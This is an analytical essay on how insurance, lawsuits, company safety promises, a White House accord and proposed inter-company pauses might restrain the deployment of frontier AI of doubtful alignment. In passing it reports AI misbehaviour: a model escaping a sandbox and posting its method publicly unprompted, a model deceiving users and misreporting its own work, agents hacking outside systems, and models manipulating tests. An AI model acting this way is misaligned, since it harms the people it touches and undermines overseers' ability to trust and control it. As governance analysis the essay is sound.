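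W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, went further with an "absolute" exclusion that removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. It applies to several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and those that cover professional mistakes. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Insurers worry less about a single big loss than about thousands of customers suffering the same loss at once because they all rely on the same model.

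Other insurers are selling cover for AI. Since 2025, Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, has sold policies that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells cover for agents that have passed its own set of tests. Such testing is roughly the outside check that Weil hoped insurers would provide. For now, though, these policies cover ordinary failures such as wrong answers and leaked data, and testing for those reveals little about what an agent would do with real power.

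Frontier developers have relatively little insurance. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though some people familiar with the policy thought the true figure was much lower. $300 million is 0.015 percent of the $2 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have delayed a deployment because it couldn't get insurance. This is not very surprising, since the law doesn't require developers to have any. When a policy excludes a loss, the company bears it, or the victim does if the company can't pay. Exclusions could still slow adoption if a hospital or a bank decided not to use an agent that its insurer wouldn't cover, but nobody seems to have measured this.

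### Doubts without a victim

Every change companies are known to have made under pressure from lawsuits followed an injury to an identifiable person. Nobody could have sued over the hypothetical coding agent before its release, because nobody had lost anything. A lawyer might have privately persuaded a company not to release a similar model without outsiders ever knowing, but there is no public example.

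OpenAI's slowdown after the Hugging Face attack is the closest thing to an example of liability restraining deployment, but the dates don't favour that explanation. OpenAI announced the slowdown six weeks before LASST sued and three months before California did. It may have expected lawsuits, but it had also just suffered a very public failure, and Congress was already drafting bills about it.

LASST's suit could still matter for deployment because it asks for a court order to prevent another attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If a judge granted the order and OpenAI could not be sure its agents would obey, the only safe way to comply might be to cut those agents off from the internet or stop running them, even inside the company. Doubt about the agents' behaviour would then have led to a real restraint on deployment, but it would bind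 only OpenAI, and only because its agents had already attacked someone.

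## Company promises to withhold unsafe systems

A developer can hold back its own model before the model hurts anyone, without waiting for a new law or a court order. Most frontier developers have promised to do this under certain conditions. These promises can cover internal use and doubts about alignment, which few laws cover, but the company that makes a promise also interprets it and can change it.

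### What a promise to halt contains

Companies put these promises in their safety frameworks. A typical framework sets a threshold, lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses it, and names a person or committee to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical coding agent has promised not to sell any model that can break into a well-defended network until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The agent crosses the threshold, the testers can't get past its safeguards, and a committee of executives approves the release. The review doesn't cover the agent's habit of hiding mistakes, because the framework has no threshold for it.

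Most promises also have exceptions, and the important ones concern competitors. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind likewise warns that how far it follows its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures.

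Competitors matter even more in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If the company has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs.

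Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is in a close race and at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Carlsmith worries about. It does write that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover.

Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. Anthropic recommends that any developer who reaches it make a strong argument that its systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It firmly plans to describe the risk in its regular risk reports.

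Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decisions on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve it. The chief executive and the officer can propose changes to the policy, including removing a requirement that they halt, but the board must approve any change after consulting the trust.

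### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more joined later. The companies promised to test models before release, let outsiders take part in the testing, protect their model weights and share information about risks, but they did not promise to withhold a model that did badly in testing.

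In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Eleven companies got zero for protecting their model weights, though some of them may have had protections they didn't disclose.

Sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Seoul commitments at an international summit in May 2024, and four more signed later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

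By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a safety framework. xAI produced a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They calculated that a company could reach 52 percent by copying the best existing practice on every criterion, so unattainable criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

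Even when a company has a framework, people can disagree about whether it has kept its word. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

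Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. The May 2025 edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, still described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

The company kept the part of this promise that took effect. That same month, it could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would give serious help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon. It released the model with the stricter safeguards that the policy required, including filters on users' questions and the model's answers.

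Anthropic also made the promise easier to keep. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to design the tests for each level of danger before building models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before the stricter safeguards took effect, it decided that those safeguards didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. It said the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and much less from theft.

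Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the update of 24 February 2026 the most significant the policy has had. Until then, Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It replaced this commitment with the conditional promises about competitors, a regular risk report, and a "roadmap" of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. It has met at least one of these goals, which concerned chemical and biological misuse. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its own filters, almost three months ahead of the target date.

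Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that found the highest standard of protection against theft by foreign states "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that would have defeated the purpose.

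The other reason was competition. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Critics replied that a promise that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep was never worth much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. He says they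 also told him to hold the company accountable.

The old promise already had an exception. A footnote in the previous version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Anthropic changed the policy before that happened, and concedes in the new version that the situation it fears, in which responsible developers pause and careless ones overtake them, "has not yet arisen".

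Anthropic's argument about competition is sound but incomplete. In the earlier example of ten developers who each hold back with probability 0.9, making one of them certain to hold back raises the chance that all ten do only from 35 to 39 percent. A pause by the leading developer would have more effect, since nobody else could yet build the same system, and Anthropic did retain a promise for that case. Still, the episode is evidence for the deployment premise, since the developer with the best-known promise to stop gave it up because it expected others to continue.

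In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February change. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't all agree on what Anthropic should have done instead.

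### Nine weeks without a public release

Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld a model from the public. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to about a dozen large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs and could write code to exploit them. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with new safeguards.

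Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales because of a risk to other people, which counts against a strong version of the deployment premise, although the risk was misuse rather than misalignment. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the technical document it published with the model, that its scaling policy had not required the restriction, so its leaders were using their judgement rather than keeping a promise.

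Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by nearly every measure, but thought it probably also carried the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, because a very capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In one test, a researcher asked an early version to break out of a sealed-off computer. It did, and then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

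These doubts had a small effect on internal use. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to review a model's alignment before letting its staff use it widely. It then gave staff and partners access but withheld the model from the public. This is a sensible way to keep a hacking tool from criminals, but it would be a poor way to contain a system with goals of its own, because that system would have been working inside Anthropic and on the software of some of the world's largest companies.

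### Two delays in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI provides a better example of a company holding back a model over alignment concerns. On 28 September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026) reports in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model did poorly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

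OpenAI kept a model with much the same faults as the hypothetical coding agent off the market before it had hurt anyone. Nobody outside the company is known to have forced the decision. So developers do not always deploy a useful system when they doubt its alignment.

However, OpenAI was under unusual pressure. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and got into government websites (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The *New York Times* reported the next day that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. Customers didn't wait long for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was available by mid-November.

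GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, but Carlsmith worries about systems that pass them. OpenAI's standard would not have stopped a model that hid its deception until after the launch.

Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Such safeguards could help with misuse and misalignment. Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause applies to general release, so it may not limit what the company does with the model internally.

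Anthropic's shares rose after it paused the release, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but a short delay may do a developer little harm. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a competitor that kept working could extend the tasks its agents complete by about 30 percent in six weeks and tenfold in a year. This may be why developers now announce short delays fairly readily but avoid promising to stop for as long as a doubt lasts.

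### The White House accord

The day after OpenAI dropped its model, President Trump and six executives signed a two-page voluntary accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

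- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that problems get fixed.

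The accord explicitly addresses alignment, which the June executive order did not, and monitoring would start during training, before internal deployment. But the companies did not commit to withholding any system. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring missed half of its agents' deceptive acts, the board committee would be expected to get the problem fixed, but the company could keep selling the agents in the meantime. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to.

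Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Supporters see it as a start. Zuckerberg said it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do", and the signers accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks.

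The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's SI Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

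No public document specifies what makes an auditor independent, how much the auditor may see, what the minimum standards must contain or whether anyone outside will read the results. METR's reviews of Anthropic showed that access matters a great deal. The auditors also have no date by which to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor whose first report arrives in the summer, after several more releases.

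A company that misses a deadline in its voluntary pledge faces no announced penalty. It might get bad publicity, and it might worry about an administration that had already forced one signer to withdraw its models. That worry could push companies to meet their deadlines, but it depends on what officials care about. Trump also promised on the day of the signing not to limit the technology's development.

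### Whether a court could enforce a promise

A promise to the public is usually not a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. Developers can make firmer promises to someone with bargaining power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and it agreed with them that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model. The attorneys general are much better placed than a member of the public to enforce that agreement, though the committee can still choose not to use its power.

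Breaking a promise can also count as deception, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC's first case against Facebook over broken privacy promises ended in 2012 with an order and no fine. It fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, after the company had violated the order. A developer that secretly broke its promise to halt might similarly get an order and no fine the first time. If the developer announced the change beforehand, as Anthropic did, it would be hard to show that the developer had misled anyone. The FTC would also have to choose to act, and Duball points out that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

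Investors can also sue over misleading statements, but companies protect themselves by warning of risks. Anthropic's share prospectus cautions that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits" could have real-world consequences. Even if a suit succeeded, it would compensate shareholders for a fall in the share price but wouldn't stop the company from deploying a model.

In a negligence case, a broken promise would be useful evidence that the developer knew a safeguard was necessary and could have provided it. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case in which a court required more than common practice. The court ruled against the owners of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a three-month wait that costs the invented company $500 million would be reasonable care if it prevented more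 than $500 million of expected harm, even if no competitor would have waited.

American courts generally treat a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, without holding the company to every rule it wrote. A rule's value to a plaintiff would depend on its wording. Anthropic's old commitment not to deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards could help a plaintiff more than its present statement that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

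## Agreements between companies to hold back together

A developer that won't promise to stop alone might agree to stop if its competitors do. By late 2026 the heads of several frontier developers were openly asking for an agreement like this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

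### Two companies and one decision

Suppose two companies each have a model whose alignment is in doubt, and each must decide whether to deploy it without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one company gets, in made-up units that combine its profit with its share of the harm from any disaster.

| | The other withholds | The other deploys |
|---|---|---|
| This company withholds | 3 | 0 |
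| This company deploys | 4 | 1 |

Both companies would be better off if neither deployed, but each gains by deploying. If *p* is the probability that the other company withholds, withholding has an average payoff of 3*p*, while deploying has an average payoff of 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. Deploying is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so even a company that completely trusts its competitor to withhold will deploy.

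If penalties or fear of disaster cut the reward for deploying alone from 4 to 2, the expected reward for deploying is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Withholding has an expected reward of 3*p*, so it is better when *p* is above one half. This is the kind of race Carlsmith described, in which each side wants to go slowly if the other does. In general, if the reward for deploying alone is *d*, and *d* is less than 3, withholding is better when *p* is above 1/(4 − *d*). At 2.5, a company has to be more than about 67 percent sure that its competitor will withhold. At 3 or more, withholding is never better, even if the company is certain that its competitor will withhold.

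An agreement can supply the penalty. If inspectors catch a breach with probability *q* and the penalty is *F*, the average reward for deploying alone falls by *qF*. To cut that reward from 4 to 2, the penalty must be 2 if inspectors catch every breach, 4 if they catch half, and 20 if they catch one in ten. Inspections also give each company a reason to believe that the other is complying, which raises *p*.

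A law would work better than a private agreement because it can penalise both companies for deploying. When one company breaks a private agreement, the other usually no longer has to keep it, so only the first is penalised. If a law makes the expected penalty for deploying greater than 1 for either company, deploying yields less than 3 against a competitor that withholds and less than 0 against one that deploys. Withholding is then the better choice whatever the competitor does, so neither company needs to trust the other.

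More competitors make a private agreement harder to sustain. Suppose that withholding pays off only if every competitor withholds, and that each does so independently with probability 0.9. With six competitors, the chance that all withhold is 53 percent. With seven, it falls to 48 percent, and deploying becomes the better choice even if the reward for deploying alone is cut to 2.

Companies have more reason to hold back if they face the same choice repeatedly, because each can threaten to retaliate next time. If each round matters *s* times as much as the one before, then under the original payoffs a company gets 3/(1 − *s*) when both companies always withhold. If it deploys once and its competitor deploys forever after, it gets 4 + *s*/(1 − *s*). Withholding is better when *s* is above one third, which is not a demanding condition. But a company has little reason to fear retaliation if it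 expects its next model to build the ones after it and so put the company permanently ahead.

### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, proposes such an agreement. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. The developers then study the dangerous ability and take precautions, and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

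Any such agreement needs a trigger that every member accepts in advance. Here the trigger is a failed test of ability, so the hypothetical coding agent that hides its mistakes would activate the agreement only if the members had added tests for deception.

The members also need a way to check on one another. Alaga and Schuett offer four versions, which differ mainly in how they do so. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and the public puts pressure on companies that refuse. In the second, developers agree collectively to pause. In the third, they all use the same auditor, who can apply the same tests to everyone and see results that no company would show a competitor. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

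Breaking the agreement has to cost a company more than it would earn by doing so. Each member could put down a deposit and lose it if it deployed during a pause. The hypothetical coding agent would earn its maker $500 million in three months, so a deposit of less than that would not deter the company from breaking a three-month pause, even if the auditor were certain to notice.

Finally, the agreement must be open to new members, because a company outside it can catch up while the members wait. Members could attract such a company with shared safety research or early warnings about dangerous abilities. Pressuring it to join is riskier, because if the members persuaded cloud providers to refuse it service, the company could sue the members for organising a boycott.

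If companies agree that they will all stop when one of them fails a test, a company that reports a problem doesn't lose ground to its competitors, as it would if it had promised to stop alone. But a company that has fallen behind could gain from failing a test, because its failure would stop the leaders too. The leaders would want tests that they expect to pass. An independent auditor would reduce both problems.

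The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the closest thing to a standing body for such agreements. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This resembles the notification step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but the members did not agree to pause when notified.

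### When holding back is illegal

Alaga and Schuett regarded antitrust law as one of the main obstacles. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as unlawful without asking whether it did any good. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Violations can bring criminal charges, and customers or competitors who lost money can sue for three times their loss. Two developers who agreed to keep their new models off the market until March would appear to be limiting output.

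Safety is a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that such an argument should be made to Congress.

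Competitors have more freedom to write safety standards together, as long as they don't rig the process against anyone. An agreement to run the same tests and publish the results would be fairly safe legally. An agreement not to release models that fail the tests would be riskier, and an agreed release date riskier still. Each company may also decide on its own to delay after reading that a competitor has done so, but it has to be careful about what it offers in public. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, because its executives had used a call with investors to describe how they would end a price war if their competitor cooperated.

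European law is similar, though it allows some agreements that benefit consumers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows why regulators distrust technical agreements between competitors, which can reduce safety as well as improve it.

American companies have a few ways to get protection:

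- They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.
- They can register a joint research venture or a standards body under a 1993 law, which limits plaintiffs to their actual losses. But the law excludes most agreements that restrict what members sell or what they research separately, and those are the restrictions that matter here.
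- The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this during the coronavirus pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.
- Congress can pass an exemption, or make the restraint compulsory. A company that delays because the law requires it isn't colluding with anyone.

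White House support for the September accord does not exempt it from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. By early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor the FTC was publicly known to have cleared an agreement between AI developers to hold back.

### From an employees' letter to a speed limit

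The push for such an agreement began with the companies' staff. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", using "pacing" to mean deliberately limiting how fast AI advances, without a general halt. The signers, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

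Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and said it expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz argued for doing the groundwork early, because companies and governments that start only when they need to cooperate will be too late or will have to use much worse methods.

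Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come for a joint slowdown. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His case therefore rests partly on misalignment, unlike the government's case for stopping Fable 5.

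Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The last step was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

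According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft expressed support within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Their support is encouraging but weak evidence that they would hold back. In both versions of the two-company example, a company that secretly intends to deploy does better if the other withholds, so it would also call for restraint.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned from agreements to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a federal law with five elements, which Parekh summarises. Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks whenever they started to train a model or use it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do. A waiting period would delay the use of a much more capable model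 to improve the next one. Above certain capability thresholds, companies could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

A law like this would avoid the antitrust problem and penalise every company that broke the rules. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

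### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei recommends a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. During those 14 days, Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work.

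The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about Amodei's offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wanted the driver to stop, and now thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 85. For the sake of argument, he assumed six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. A wait of 14 days per generation would total 84 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would total between a year and a year and a half. Even these totals are upper limits, since researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

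Competitors would also have trouble checking that a company had waited, because a breach would happen inside its laboratory. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that could help: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. If the logs showed a new model doing capability research on day five, an evaluator would know that something was wrong.

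But a competitor could not read those logs, just as it could not read what Anthropic redacted from METR's autumn assessment. It would have to rely on the evaluators, who may not be sure themselves. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Companies that want to agree on a limit need something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means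 that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 41 percent, and a loss of 0.69 means about 50 percent.

Pachocki proposes common limits on training, based on perplexity and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He gives two reasons. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and today's main methods of auditing alignment to get worse.

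Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman put the idea in broader terms in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair complaint about the essay's wording, since evolving limits could be loosened until they no longer constrained anyone. Pachocki's version is harder to dismiss because it specifies a number and a kind of milestone.

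Companies may have little time to agree on the number. OpenAI's published figures cover 13 models, tested on code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A model would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.02 at the old rate, but less than seven weeks at the new one.

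Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed Pachocki's article and wanted to collaborate, but found three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises these drawbacks.

The most serious problem with an agreement to limit loss is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Developers produced the reasoning models of recent years through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had losses of about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below 0.89, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more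 capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that OpenAI's perplexity curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

Companies can also change the figure without changing the model's abilities much, by changing how they set up the training or format the test. The figures are hard to compare even when no company manipulates them. As Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models are equally uncertain about a passage, with a total loss of 900. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. By this measure, the second has reached Pachocki's window and the first is far from it. Measuring the loss per character would correct for this.

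Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this kind of training has its own alignment problems. A poorly chosen limit could therefore leave companies with models that are just as capable but less well aligned. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

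Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are more favourable, though they add objections. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they would need to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. The larger worry is that companies could keep finding better training methods without using them while they respect the limit, so whoever breaks it first could jump ahead.

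In the two-company example, the reward for deploying alone therefore grows the longer both hold back. If it rises from 2 to 2.5, each company needs to be 67 percent sure that the other will hold back, up from 50 percent. If it reaches 3, the agreement collapses. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit research on training methods as well. They still think a perplexity limit alone would help, because it would delay progress and companies could improve the standard later.

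### Which proposals respond to doubts about alignment

| Proposal | What sets it off | What lets a company go ahead | Would a doubt about alignment be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A failed test for dangerous abilities | Reaching agreed safety thresholds | Only if the tests include deception |
| Waiting period | Training a much more capable model | The end of the wait | No |
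| Thresholds in the November essay | Reaching a level of capability | Matching gains in safety and security | Above the threshold, probably |
| Evolving limits | Reaching a level of capability | Sufficient safeguards | Above the threshold, if filters and monitoring don't count as sufficient |
| Perplexity limits | Reaching a set loss, or another measure | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Above the limit, yes |

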